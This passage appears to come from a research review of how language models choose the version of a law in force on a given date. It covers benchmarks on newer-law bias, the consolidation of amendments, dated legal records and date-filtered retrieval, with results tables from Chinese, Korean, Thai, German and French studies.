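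Huang and colleagues also compared old-law scores with scores on three general tests: GPQA (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests rank the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| General test | Model settings compared | No hint | Weak hint | Strong hint |
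|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 13 | 0.146 | 0.467 | 0.456 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13 | 0.163 | 0.549 | 0.577 |
| LiveCodeBench | 10 | 0.189 | 0.697 | 0.758 |

Without a hint, models' general ability was almost unrelated to whether they chose the right version. With a hint, the stronger models tended to do better, which fits the idea that they could do the task once pointed to it. But with 13 settings, a rank correlation has to reach roughly 0.56 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and most of the settings are the same few models with reasoning on and off. The correlation may therefore reflect little more than hints helping models that reason.

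To explain the bias, Huang and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning is responsible. This is the stage of training that rewards a model for correct final answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. They suspect that it makes models explore fewer lines of reasoning, so that a model settles on the familiar law before it considers any other. As a measure of exploration they used entropy, which captures how uncertain the model is about its next word:

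H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability that the model gives to each possible next word v. H is 0 when one word has probability 1, and about 0.69 when two words each have probability 0.5. The researchers averaged H over the places in the model's reasoning that mention law names, effective dates or retroactivity.

They could do this only for four models with public parameters. In all four, hints raised both the entropy and the old-law score. For Qwen3-30B, the strong hint raised entropy from 0.315 to 0.462 and the score from 0.020 to 0.450. For Qwen3-235B, entropy rose from 0.253 with the weak hint to 0.266 with the strong one, but the score stayed at 0.52.

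Huang and colleagues didn't change the training, so, as they acknowledge, these measurements can't show that reinforcement learning caused the bias. The rise in entropy may also be a side effect of the hint. A model that has just read about old and new law will write about both, and a sentence that weighs two statutes has more places where either name could come next. Testing the explanation would require comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning, with the same prompt.

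### How good is the answer key?

The answer key records which law the court cited, so if the court cited the wrong law, the key is wrong too. Two authors with legal training checked about 1% of the judgments, mainly to see whether the program had extracted the text correctly. A program that collects citations could also record the wrong law when a judge cites a detailed provision of the Code in the reasoning but the old law governs the case.

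Applying the exceptions that favour the newer law can require judgment about whether the Code "better protects" someone's rights, so a model that names the Code for an event in 2019 may have an argument that another judge would have accepted. This probably makes a perfect score unattainable, but it can't explain a score of 0.014, because the courts in these cases all considered the old law to be the right one.

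The Civil Code is also an unusual legal change. Most amendments alter an article and keep the law's name, but the Contract Law became a book of the Code, so choosing a version in this benchmark largely means choosing a name. Because the Code kept much of the older statutes' content, a model that cites it for a 2019 event may state the correct rule under the wrong name. A court would still call that an error, but it might not change who wins.

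### Changed case law in Korea

*CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) tests a similar skill on Korean law, with prompts that describe the legal change explicitly. In one question, a court has convicted a doctor of performing an abortion and suspended the sentence. The prompt explains that the Constitutional Court later found the abortion provisions incompatible with the constitution, so acts prosecuted under them no longer counted as crimes. The model has to pick the timing under which a court would still reach the original result. The four options place the act and the trial at different points relative to this ruling and an earlier one that upheld the provisions. A court would convict only if both the act and the trial came before the earlier ruling.

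The benchmark has 100 such questions: 44 about constitutional rulings, 48 about courts that reversed their own case law, and only 8 about amended statutes. Guessing would give 25%. The models found it much harder to identify the timing when the old norm applied:

| Model and reasoning setting | Old norm applies | New norm applies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 5.3% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5, low | 42.7% | 74.7% |
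| GPT-5, high | 49.3% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | 20.0% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 62.0% |

A score of 0% or 5% is much worse than guessing, so these models consistently favored the wrong options. A little reasoning removed most of the gap for Gemini 3 Flash and a good part of it for GPT-5. Extra effort helped much less in the Chinese benchmark under the default prompt, probably because the Korean prompts include the fact that the law changed and how, which is a strong hint. Jung and colleagues picked clear-cut changes and excluded contested ones, so real disputes are probably harder. Few of their questions concern amendments, so their results mostly show that newer-law bias extends to case law and to statutes that a constitutional court has rejected.

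### The newest law or the most familiar one?

*LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests a different description of the bias. It used invented amendments to test five systems that predict the outcome of court cases. The researchers divided articles of law into components, such as who acts, what they do and what sentence follows, and defined 31 kinds of revision, such as widening a rule's scope, removing a condition or changing the length of a sentence.

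No court has applied an invented rule, so there are no real judgments to check predictions against. Han and colleagues instead worked out how each revision should affect the prediction. If a revision doesn't touch the facts of a case, the outcome should stay the same, and if it removes a condition the case depended on, the outcome should change. The systems did well when the outcome should stay the same and badly when it should change. Language models adapted noticeably better only when the revision changed the punishment. All the systems also did worse when a revision was implicit in the new wording than when the text stated it explicitly, which suggests they were partly matching keywords.

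Newer-law bias seems to predict the opposite of these failures, although Huang and colleagues write that it directly explains them. In LawShift the amended text is the newest law, so a model that always preferred the newest law would have adopted it. The models instead relied on outdated concepts from their training data, according to a summary in *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a benchmark for Taiwanese law. A preference for whichever version the model knows best would explain both sets of results. In Chinese civil law that version is probably the Code, which courts and lawyers had been writing about for years before these models were trained.

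If this is right, newer-law bias and staleness have the same cause. The bias should then reverse for a provision amended just before the knowledge cutoff, because the model is more familiar with the old text. Neither the Chinese nor the Korean benchmark tests this prediction.

The text a model is given also matters. When Bae supplied only the current law, answers leaned towards the newer rule in the Korean cases, where the current text no longer contained the old rule. This didn't happen in the German cases, where a transitional clause still contained the applicable value.

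### What the wrong version costs

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) measured how often using the wrong version of a Thai law leads to a wrong answer. In a case the Thai Supreme Court heard in 2014, for example, a woman had died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed her old-age payment from the social security fund. The court refused because the section then in force didn't list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them, so a model that applies the current text would wrongly award the money to the sister.

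Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 156,650 decisions from four Thai courts and found that 50.7% cite at least one provision that has since been amended or repealed. For the Supreme Court alone, the figure is 67.1%.

Their benchmark has 1,670 cases from three courts. Thirteen models with public parameters answered each case twice, once with the text of the law in force when the case was decided and once with the current text. A panel of three language models graded the answers from 0 to 10 on the scale that Thai bar examiners use. Using the current text lowered scores by an average of 0.25 points if the legislature had amended a cited section, and by 0.79 points if it had repealed one, since the model then had no current provision to read.

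For amended sections, the current text lowered scores only when the amendment had changed the rule. The loss was 0.45 points in those 428 cases and zero in the other 331, where the legislature had changed only the wording. The size of an edit was a poor predictor of the loss. One amendment changed a single cross-reference in the Bankruptcy Act, which withdrew protection from some buyers who had acted in good faith. In a wording-only change, the Civil and Commercial Code now divides marital property between "each spouse" instead of between the man and the woman, but the shares are the same.

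These averages look small partly because most of the 13 models weren't good at Thai law. Their verdicts matched the court's only about 60% of the time even when the law had not changed, and the correct text raised agreement by only 1.6 percentage points for amended law and 4.5 for repealed law. Most of the benefit was in the quality of the reasoning. Stronger models lost more when given the current text. On repealed law, Muse Glimmer 30B, the best of the 13, lost 1.35 points, while the weak OpenThai 2.0 Legal lost 0.27. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also ranked leading commercial models, with Claude Fable 5.1 first at 7.78 out of 10, but tested them only on the law in force at the time. We therefore don't know how much the current text would lower their scores, though the trend among the 13 suggests that they would lose more.

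An automatic check of citations would miss nearly all of this, because the section numbers were usually still right. When the rule had changed, the overlap between the sections the model cited and those the court cited fell by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also reviewed 53 legal benchmarks and found that only nine identify the version of the law behind each answer. The score on one of the 53, TALD-Bench, depends on the version, although they say that none of the benchmarks grades models on it. They also overlook Li and colleagues' questions about which version was in force.

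The Thai benchmark doesn't test whether a model can choose the version, because the researchers' software chose it by the date of the court's decision. That date can point to the wrong version. *Modeling the Diachronic Evolution of Legal Norms* (2025) gives the example of a tax statute that is in force by October but applies only to taxable events from the following January. A court ruling in November on the current year's taxes would apply the old statute, but a lookup by decision date would return the new one.

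## Building a dated record of the law

A program can look up the version of a rule that was in force on a given date only if somebody has recorded when each version began and ended. Legislatures seldom produce that record. They pass amending acts, which are mostly instructions for changing older texts, and editors then merge the changes and date each new version.

### From amending act to dated version

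*Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes* (Prior, Hof and colleagues, 2025) gives a simplified example from the German Civil Code. Under the old text, volunteer board members who earned up to 3,000 euros a year were liable only for intentional or grossly negligent acts. The amending act's instruction was to replace "3,000" with "5,000". An editor writes out the paragraph with the new figure and sets the old version to end and the new one to start on the day the change takes effect.

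A version's interval, written [start, end), includes the start date but not the end date, so no day belongs to two versions. The latest version has no end date until an amendment or repeal ends it. *Modeling the Diachronic Evolution of Legal Norms* proposes a model that takes these dates from legislative events. An insertion starts a version, a repeal ends one, and a change of wording ends one version and starts the next.

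Editors also keep an *amendment record*, a list of which instrument changed which provision and from what date. On legislation.gov.uk, the British government's legislation website, one column of this record shows whether each change has been merged into the text. *Changes applied to text* explains that the entry is "Yes", "Not yet", or, for changes that the editors won't merge, "N/A".

Mistakes carry forward because amendments build on each other. In another of Prior and colleagues' examples, one amendment to the Criminal Code inserts a sentence about damage above 10,000 euros, and the next changes words inside that sentence. An editor who missed the first amendment could not apply the second.

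Silber (2023), in *Towards an Automatic Consolidation of French Law*, holds that editors must apply changes to the letter, without interpreting them. But amending acts sometimes conflict with each other in substance or timing. In a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the French government blamed such conflicts for some of the errors that people had reported in its merged texts.

A start and an end date aren't always enough to establish what the law is. One act can narrow or extend another without changing its wording. The British editors record such changes in notes below the text, so a program that only compares wordings will miss them. An amendment may also apply only in Wales. The site's *Glossary* for people who reuse its data explains that two versions of the same section then run side by side, one for Wales and one for the rest of the United Kingdom. A program therefore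 needs the place as well as the date to choose between them.

### Whether the merged text is the law

The consolidated text of a law is usually not the legally authoritative version. In France, for example, the government says the consolidated text on Légifrance, the official legal website, has no legal value in litigation. Parties can rely only on the amending texts in the authenticated official gazette. The same office, DILA, produces both the consolidated text and the gazette.

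The Publications Office of the EU says its normal deadline for merging changes is a few days. For French law, users can see and compare earlier wordings with ChronoLégi, described in a DILA user guide (2021). Each version of an article has its own identifier, and another identifier links all its versions, according to pylegifrance's *CID, consolidation and versioning*, the notes to a third-party programming tool. These links make it possible to build a versioned collection of French law.

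The consolidated texts on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, have no legal effect, and only the acts in the Official Journal are authentic. In the United States, the eCFR website continuously updates its text of federal regulations, but the annual Code of Federal Regulations remains the official edition.

British merged texts have a firmer standing because the government publishes both the original and the revised versions under the authority of the official printer, according to the Publications Office of the EU's *United Kingdom* entry, but they take longer to appear. The website's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* give a target of three months after an amendment takes effect, though most amendments are merged much sooner. Until then, a box at the top of the page lists the outstanding changes, but new legislation typically takes four to eight weeks to reach that list. An amendment that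 takes effect soon after Parliament passes it can therefore be missing from both the text and the list for some weeks, and a program that checks citations against the site would report the old section as current.

A dated version can also hide the warning that some changes have not been merged into the text. The site's page for the *Compulsory Purchase (Vesting Declarations) Act 1981* as it stood on 10 August 2016 has a notice that unmerged changes are shown only in the latest or the prospective view. An agent that requests the text for a past date would also need to open the latest view to check for them.

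The record of older law is incomplete. For most British Acts that editors first revised before March 2019, dated versions go back only to February 1991, and some revoked regulations have no past versions.

Germany has the weakest public record of the countries here. Its official website offers nearly all federal law as structured files, but only in the current version, as *Measuring Law Over Time* (2021) notes. That study used past versions from juris, a commercial provider, and its researchers are not allowed to share the texts. The official gazette has published amending acts since 1949 but doesn't merge them into the laws they amend. Prior and colleagues took the old versions of German laws for their 2026 test questions from a privately run website with no official standing.

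Even the official text of current German law can be out of date. A data protection act for telecommunications took effect on 14 May 2024, but the official site still hadn't merged it on 30 July 2025. Courts have also applied outdated rules. In October 2019, a court in Baden-Württemberg banned evening and Sunday afternoon matches at SC Freiburg's new football stadium because of noise limits that a revised regulation had replaced two years earlier. The new limits were five decibels higher.

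### Provisions that have no start date

The British *Sustainable and Secure Buildings Act 2004* is a good example of how untidy commencement can be. Parliament passed it in September 2004. Some sections came into force two months later, and the Act left the rest to the minister, who could choose "different days" for "different purposes". More than twenty years on, the website's text, up to date to January 2026, shows these results:

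| Section | Status on the website |
|---|---|
| 2, 8 and 9 | In force from 1 February 2006 |
| 4 | Partly in force: subsections 1 to 3 and 5, but not 4 |
| 5 | Prospective |
| 7 | In force from 1 February 2006 for specified purposes |

"Prospective" means that a provision, or a change to it, has not come into force and may have no date set. Section 5 would end some exemptions from building rules, including those for educational buildings, but no minister has ever brought it into force. In the site's data, a prospective version has no start date. A program that treats a missing start date as "always valid" would wrongly show a school as having lost its exemption. A single in-force label per section isn't enough either, because section 4 is only partly in force and section 7 is in force only for some purposes.

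A dated view can also include text that wasn't valid on the chosen date. The page for part of the *Vehicle Excise and Registration Act 1994* as of 24 July 2002 has a warning about this in its status line. An agent that copies the provisions without that line loses the only sign that some of them weren't valid then.

Légifrance labels versions as in force, in force from a later date, or repealed. The eCFR uses a link to flag a published amendment that hasn't yet taken effect, and often keeps only the number of a removed section and the word "Reserved". The EU's publications office stores metadata about each act, with separate codes for entry into force, application and partial application. But about a hundred of the application dates that Vagnoni and Palmirani collected were placeholders such as 1001-01-01 or 9999-99-99, which a program that doesn't check for them could read as real dates.

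### Formats that carry the dates

Several standards let publishers store these dates in machine-readable form. Akoma Ntoso, which the EU institutions use and the British site offers as a download, marks up the legal text itself. It has one list of labels for changes to a rule's force, including a finding that it is unconstitutional, and another for changes to its efficacy, including postponement and retroactivity. The lists correspond roughly to whether a rule is in force and whether it is applicable.

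Article 6 of the Brazilian constitution, which lists social rights, can serve as an example. The constitution dates from 5 October 1988, and Amendment 26 added "housing" to the list on 14 February 2000. In simplified Akoma Ntoso, the first version looks roughly like this:

```xml
<lifecycle source="#editor">
  <eventRef eId="e1" date="1988-10-05" type="generation" source="#constitution"/>
  <eventRef eId="e2" date="2000-02-14" type="amendment" source="#amendment26"/>
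</lifecycle>
<temporalData source="#editor">
  <temporalGroup eId="period1">
    <timeInterval refersTo="#inForce" start="#e1" end="#e2"/>
  </temporalGroup>
</temporalData>

<article eId="art_6" period="#period1"> (text without "housing") </article>
```

The first block lists the two events, each with its date and source instrument. The second block defines a period from one event to the other, and the article's `period` attribute assigns the wording to that period. The version with "housing" would have its own period, starting at `e2`.

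The European Legislation Identifier (ELI) describes whole documents. It gives each law a stable identifier, which can include a date to specify a version, and metadata such as dates of validity and applicability. LegalRuleML marks up individual rules that a lawyer has extracted from a text, and can record separately when each rule is in force and when it has effects.

*Modeling the Diachronic Evolution of Legal Norms* criticises the document-based formats for scattering a law's history across files. LexML, a Brazilian standard, records each amendment in both the amending act's file and the amended law's file, and software has to match the two entries by their details. The paper instead gives each amendment a single record that points to the amending provision, the version that ended and the version that began. This design builds on LRMoo, a model that librarians developed to separate a work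 from its editions. A program could use it to trace the word "housing" in article 6 to article 1 of Amendment 26. The main practical problem, which the paper concedes, is that someone has to extract every change reliably from ordinary legal prose to fill such a database.

### Extracting dates from EU acts

Vagnoni and Palmirani tested how well software can find the clauses that set these dates. They tried three approaches on 15,286 EU regulations and directives from 2010 to 2020 and checked the results against the EU's own metadata. The first used regular expressions, which are fixed text patterns such as "shall enter into force". The second used spaCy, a language-processing library that recognises dates and references. The third sent the last part of each act to a language model, which had to return each date and calculate relative ones from the publication date.

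| Method | Precision | Recall | Correct dates | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | 69.1% | 70.3% | 48.5% of 26,397 | About 5 minutes |
| spaCy | 63.0% | 65.9% | 31.2% of 14,073 | About 3 hours |
| Language model | 61.0% | 40.9% | 32.6% of 1,834 | About 4 hours for 5% of the acts |

(Precision is the share of a method's finds that were correct, and recall is the share of the clauses in the answer key that it found. The paper's running text gives slightly different date figures for two of the methods.)

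The simplest method performed best, probably because EU drafters follow a handbook that prescribes standard wording. It made errors on dates in the titles of regulations, dates in annex tables and unusual phrasing. The spaCy method sometimes confused entry into force with application in complicated sentences. The language model occasionally invented or misread provisions when the context was ambiguous. Vagnoni and Palmirani judged the language model best at handling retroactive clauses and acts with several dates, but they give no figures for this.

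The results are little evidence of what language models can do now. The researchers used a small model with 14 billion parameters, and the daily limit on their free service meant it processed only a twentieth of the acts. The answer key is also incomplete. Some corrections to acts have no dates in the metadata, and the 2019 Brexit regulation had no calendar date to record, so a method could lose points for correctly finding such a clause.

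### Merging amendments with a language model

Programs that merge amendments are older than language models. Prior and colleagues report that a Japanese system from 2008 reached 99.47% accuracy with only sixteen text patterns, working from well-structured files. A Greek system from 2016 worked from inconsistent PDFs and reached 37.1%, or 59.4% after manual corrections. Silber's French system translates each amending act into a small program that makes the changes when it runs.

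Prior and colleagues tested whether language models could apply amendments to German law, using 908 paragraphs from four major codes that were amended between 2019 and 2025. GPT-4.1 extracted the instructions and dates from the gazette, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini applied them to the old text. They compared the result with the version on the official website and counted it as exact only if every character matched apart from spacing. They also tested 117 chains, in which the model had to apply several amendments in a row without being given the correct text in between.

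| Code | Exact after one amendment | Exact after a chain | Average chain length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal Code | 75.9% of 162 | 8 of 28 | 2.50 |
| Civil Code | 59.3% of 177 | 5 of 9 | 2.11 |
| Commercial Code | 52.8% of 254 | 10 of 37 | 2.70 |
| Income Tax Act | 30.2% of 315 | 1 of 43 | 3.19 |
| All four | 50.3% of 908 | 24 of 117 (20.5%) | 2.79 |

The fall from 50% to 21% is about what accumulating errors would produce. If each step succeeded independently half the time, a chain of average length would be correct about 15% of the time.

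Similarity scores almost completely hid the problem. On BERTScore, the merged texts averaged 0.978 out of 1 after one amendment and 0.973 after a chain of amendments. The Income Tax Act had the highest score after one amendment and the fewest exact matches. Most amendments change only a few words, so a model that returned the old paragraph unchanged would often score well too.

A legal expert graded 100 of the inexact texts by the effect each error would have if the text were law. In 27 the difference was cosmetic or barely mattered, and in 24 it had a limited technical effect. In 36 it materially changed the section, for instance by altering a threshold or an exception, and in 12 it affected people's rights or did something equally serious, such as turning "may" into "must". If these 100 are typical, about a quarter of all single amendments came out with a material error. Most errors would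 be quick to correct, since 78 of the texts needed no more than a local edit, but finding them requires comparing each text with the gazette.

Some of the errors came from garbled text extracted from the gazette's multi-column PDFs, not from the model. Prior and colleagues think this garbling explains much of the poor result for the Income Tax Act. The scores would probably be much higher with cleaner input and a current model, although the Japanese result suggests that well-structured files might help as much as a better model.

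The treatment of dates is more worrying, because the prompt for extracting amendments told GPT-4.1 that an effective date always exists and that it must never leave the field empty. That instruction could lead the model to make up a date for an act that takes effect only when a minister or a later event triggers it. The researchers also excluded five gazette issues with retroactive changes because the official website doesn't backdate its texts, which left nothing to compare them with. A working system would have to handle both triggered start dates and retroactive changes.

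### Matching old provisions to new ones

Even a complete set of versions doesn't show which old provision corresponds to which new one, because legislatures renumber and move text. *RegTrack* (Yu, Li and Ostarek, 2026) is a test of this matching built from 18 consolidated versions of six EU regulations. Annotators labelled 4,772 pairs of provisions by type of change. About 74% hadn't changed, and 266 had changed in substance.

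When the researchers supplied the matching pair, the best language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 91.6 out of 100 at classifying the change, averaged over the types of change. When it also had to find the matching provision, its score fell to 56.8. A much smaller program that compares texts by their general meaning scored slightly higher on the combined task, at 60.0. The averages are somewhat unstable because one type of change has only ten examples in the whole dataset, but this doesn't explain such a large drop. The model generally identified whether a change mattered when given the right two texts, but it often failed to find the second one.

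## Retrieving the version in force on a given date

A dated record of the law helps a model only if the search uses the dates, and standard RAG search ignores them.

### Why ordinary retrieval returns the wrong version

An ordinary RAG system cuts its documents into passages in advance and runs each passage through an *embedding model*, a program that turns text into a long list of numbers and gives similar lists to passages with similar meanings. When someone asks a question, the system converts it in the same way and gives the language model the few passages whose lists are closest to the question's, without comparing dates at any step.

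Suppose someone asks such a system for the French corporate tax rate in 2018. If the collection holds only current law, as many do, the text with the 33⅓% rate will be missing. The system returns today's article 219 and the model answers 25%. Cymbler and colleagues call this error *temporal misgrounding*. It is hard to catch because the citation is genuine, and a reader who looks up article 219 will find the 25% rate.

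Adding old versions to the collection isn't enough, because the article number matches every version equally well and the wordings are so alike that their embeddings are very close. *TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim et al., 2026) measured the similarity between versions in a collection of invented regulations and policies. Versions of the same document had average similarities of 0.61 to 0.73, while competing documents in four older sets of time-sensitive questions averaged about 0.35. Frequent amendment makes the problem worse. Article 81 of the French tax code has had 94 versions, so a search that returns the ten closest passages could return ten versions of that article.

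Ranking by similarity can even favour the wrong version. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) gives the example of asking whether Brazil's constitution recognised a right to housing in 1999. It didn't, because Amendment 26 added housing to article 6 only in 2000. But the question contains the word "housing", as does every version since the amendment, so those versions will probably rank above the 1999 text.

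Some collections store a law's original text and its amending acts as separate documents, with no merged versions. Even if a search finds all the right documents, the model must still merge them while it answers, which models often got wrong in the German consolidation test.

### Filtering by date

A date filter uses the start and end dates of each version to remove the wrong ones before the search ranks anything. Prior and colleagues built one for questions about German statutes, and their system works as follows:

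1. A text pattern extracts the date of the facts from the question.
2. The program discards every version that wasn't valid on that date.
3. The model names the statute that the question concerns.
4. The program ranks the passages left in that statute by similarity to the question and takes the best six.
5. The model receives the full paragraphs that contain those passages and writes its answer.

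For a date *d*, the filter keeps a version *v* only if

start(v) ≤ d < end(v)

A version with no end date automatically meets the end-date condition. Usually one version of each paragraph remains, so the ranking no longer has to distinguish between near-identical texts. Prior and colleagues also tried a variant without the similarity search, in which the model gets the statute's table of contents and picks which paragraphs to read.

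In one test question on the German tenancy rule, a landlord gives notice on 10 February 2025. The tenant objects by email on 20 February, and the landlord rejects the objection because it isn't a letter signed by hand. The filter discards the version of section 574b of the Civil Code that required a written objection, because that version expired at the end of 2024. The remaining version requires "text form", which section 126b defines as a legible declaration on a durable medium that names the person making it. An email meets that definition, so the objection is valid in form. If the events had happened a year earlier, the same steps would have selected the old version and led to the opposite answer.

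The question contains two dates, both in the same period. If the landlord had given notice in December 2024 and the tenant had emailed in January 2025, a different version of the law would have been in force on each date. The benchmark's model answer relies on the law in force when the tenant objected, so a pattern that extracted the first date would then retrieve the wrong version.

The filter also tests only whether a version was in force on the given date. A transitional provision can keep a case under a version that has already ended, and the filter would discard that version before the model saw it.

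### A test on French tax law

Cymbler and colleagues used a benchmark called FiscalQA Pro (August 2026) to measure the effect of dated retrieval. They used Légifrance's data service to collect the full history of the French tax code, its four annexes and the code of tax procedure. This gave them 32,436 dated versions of 8,076 articles. The oldest version dates from 1938, and the latest will take effect in 2031.

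A program scanned these histories for figures that changed from one version to the next. The researchers wrote questions about these figures, each tied to a date, and a French tax professional reviewed the questions. The 209 scored questions cover 33 articles. Most concern obscure figures such as indexed allowances and tariffs for local business taxes.

Eleven models answered every question from memory, then with the current text of the right article, and then with the version that applied on the date in the question. The last condition had two variants. In one, the researchers supplied the right article, so only the version depended on the date. In the other, a search system had to find the article too.

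The full system finds relevant articles first and then chooses the version of each, so that the results don't fill up with versions of the same article. Its search index holds only the first, middle and last versions of each article. It combines a similarity search with a keyword search and keeps the five best articles. Then it looks up the version of each that was valid on the date in the question and passes those five texts to the model.

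These are the percentages of fully correct answers for six of the models and the average for all eleven:

| Model | From memory | Right article, current text | Right article, dated text | Full search, dated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0 | 8.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.7 | 10.5 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.4 | 0.5 | 99.0 | 98.6 |
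| Qwen 3 235B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 94.7 | 97.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0 | 0.5 | 99.5 | 95.2 |
| Mean of all 11 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 99.1 | 98.3 |

A short program scored the answers. For a question about the 2018 corporate tax rate, it would convert French number formats, then search the answer for the number 219 standing alone and for a figure within a set tolerance of 33.333. An answer counts as fully correct only if it contains both. Cymbler and colleagues avoided an LLM judge because it might share the bias under test. For example, a judge model that had memorized the 25% rate could accept a fluent answer of 25%.

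This kind of scoring is easy to reproduce but crude. The researchers' check tests only whether the right figure appears, so an answer that gave both the old and the new rate would pass. It also can't grade explanations, which limits the benchmark to questions with numerical answers.

### What the French design settles in advance

The contrast between 3% and 98% partly reflects how the researchers chose the questions, which made scores near zero from memory almost inevitable. They put each candidate question to all eleven models four times, without documents, and dropped it if any model gave the right figure even once. Some models still produced the right figure on 37 of the 209 questions in the final run, which Cymbler and colleagues attribute to random variation and to models reconstructing values.

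They also dropped questions whose answer still appeared in the current text of the article. As a result, a model that reads only current law can't find the answer in it for 208 of the 209 scored questions. Cymbler and colleagues acknowledge that such a model fails partly because of how the test was designed, but they reply that it could have worked backwards from the current text, for instance by undoing an inflation adjustment. They predicted that fewer than 10% of answers would succeed that way. The average was well below 10%, though Claude Opus 4.7 scored slightly above it.

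Because of this selection, the 2.7% doesn't estimate how often a legal search tool with current law gives the right answer. That rate varies with how many real questions depend on a provision that has since changed. The study of Thai court decisions suggests that this share could be large in some legal work.

The high scores also depend on the design. Every question states its date, whereas in TALD-Bench the model must work out the decisive date from the facts. The article number appears in 175 of the 209 questions (83.7%), which makes the search much easier. It also supplies half of what is scored, so models that answered from memory found about half of the required items but almost never the right figure. Cymbler and colleagues therefore also scored the figure alone, and the results moved by less than a point on average. They add that a lawyer would often include the article number in a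 real query.

The controls show that the version made the difference. The two conditions that supplied the right article used the same prompt and differed only in which version the model read. The average rose from 2.7% with current law to 99.1% with the version in force on the given date, so the questions were answerable and the models could find the figure in the text. On the one question whose answer was still in the current text, the models given current law found it.

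Because 34 questions concern the same article, the researchers also checked whether the result depended on any single article. When they left out each article in turn, the full system's average stayed between 98.1% and 99.2%. The system missed the right version on two questions, both about article 1417, because its search did not rank that article in the top five.

Other researchers can't fully verify the 98.3% because the search system is proprietary. They can rescore its published answers but can't run it on new questions. Its embedding model was also trained on current texts of four of the 33 articles, though Cymbler and colleagues report that none of the correct historical figures appeared in that training data. The 99.1% for supplied articles doesn't depend on the search system, and others can reproduce it from the released code.

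The benchmark covers only one of the four errors that Cymbler and colleagues describe, which is substituting current law for past law. It has no questions that could expose a system that returns law not yet in force. It also leaves out questions that ask for an article "in its version prior to" some law, which contain no date to filter on. Nor does it include comparisons of the rules before and after a reform, which need two versions at once.

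### Whole cases in German law

Reading a figure off a page is a small part of legal work. Prior and colleagues tested models on short cases that call for a legal conclusion. Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote 697 cases with model answers, using dated versions of six German statutes. Two senior law students and a lawyer rejected more than half of them, for instance because an amendment had changed only the wording or because the old and new law led to the same result. The remaining 312 are of three types:

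- 115 post-cutoff questions depend on an amendment made after the models' training data ends. The tenancy case is one of them.
- 113 pre-amendment questions depend on an older version. In one, a police officer orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver on 3 March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful then, but an amendment that took effect that August would have allowed it.
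- 84 multi-provision questions require several paragraphs, at least one of them in an older version. In one, a careless audit in 2020 costs a company €1.2 million. The law then capped the auditor's liability at €1 million, and the current cap of €1.5 million would cover the whole loss.

The models answered from memory, with web search, and with the two date-filtered pipelines. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, graded each answer from 0 to 1 on its outcome, its reasoning, the provisions it cited and the version it applied. Each cell below gives the percentages of answers with perfect scores for outcome and for reasoning, in that order.

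| Model and question type | Memory | Web search | Date filter, table of contents | Date filter, similarity search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, post-cutoff | 40 / 0 | 47 / 3 | 83 / 46 | 83 / 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, post-cutoff | 24 / 0 | 63 / 17 | 83 / 50 | 87 / 51 |
| ChatGPT-5.2, pre-amendment | 50 / 12 | 47 / 26 | 73 / 48 | 73 / 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, pre-amendment | 35 / 4 | 64 / 42 | 81 / 49 | 79 / 53 |
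| DeepSeek V3.2, pre-amendment | 37 / 4 | 40 / 5 | 44 / 26 | 50 / 34 |
| ChatGPT-5.2, multi-provision | 43 / 5 | 39 / 8 | 62 / 29 | 57 / 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, multi-provision | 26 / 0 | 64 / 32 | 79 / 37 | 74 / 29 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, multi-provision | 27 / 0 | 30 / 1 | 45 / 12 | 39 / 7 |

The two date-filtered pipelines gave more correct outcomes than memory or web search in every row. Their results were close, and the differences between them on the post-cutoff questions weren't statistically significant. Prior and colleagues conclude that retrieving text from the right period matters more than how it is found.

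### Right outcomes and right reasons

On the post-cutoff questions, the filtered pipelines got 83% to 87% of outcomes right, but only 46% to 51% of answers had perfect reasoning. Part of this gap comes from the form of the questions. Many have only two possible outcomes, such as valid or invalid, so a guesser gets about half of them right. If a system works out a share *s* of such questions and guesses the rest, the share of correct outcomes is

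s + (1 − s)/2

With s = 0.70, this gives 0.85, so a system could score 85% on yes/no questions while understanding only 70% of them. The formula overstates the effect for the benchmark questions that ask for an amount.

The same problem is starker when models answer from memory. ChatGPT-5.1 got 40% of the post-cutoff outcomes right, but none of its answers had perfect reasoning. It also never refused to answer, although the prompt told models to do so when they lacked information. Someone who reads only the conclusions could not tell its lucky answers from sound ones.

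A perfect score is a demanding standard for reasoning, though. The pipelines averaged between 0.78 and 0.88 on each of the four criteria, so the imperfect answers must have earned more than half marks for reasoning. Between 70% and 75% of the answers scored perfectly for applying the right version, even though the filter let through only valid text. In the remaining cases, the search may have missed the relevant paragraph, or the model may have relied on memory.

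The scores from memory may also be somewhat too low. Models were told to rely only on the legal texts provided, but in that condition they were given none. Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer 25 of the 113 pre-amendment questions, which counted against it.

The study gives little direct evidence for the filter itself, because models with a filtered pipeline had both the statute's text and the right dates, while models answering from memory had neither. Prior and colleagues also removed the filter on a subset of questions and report that accuracy dropped substantially, but they give no figures. The French experiment is better evidence because the models always had the article and only its version changed.

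### Web search and the LLM judge

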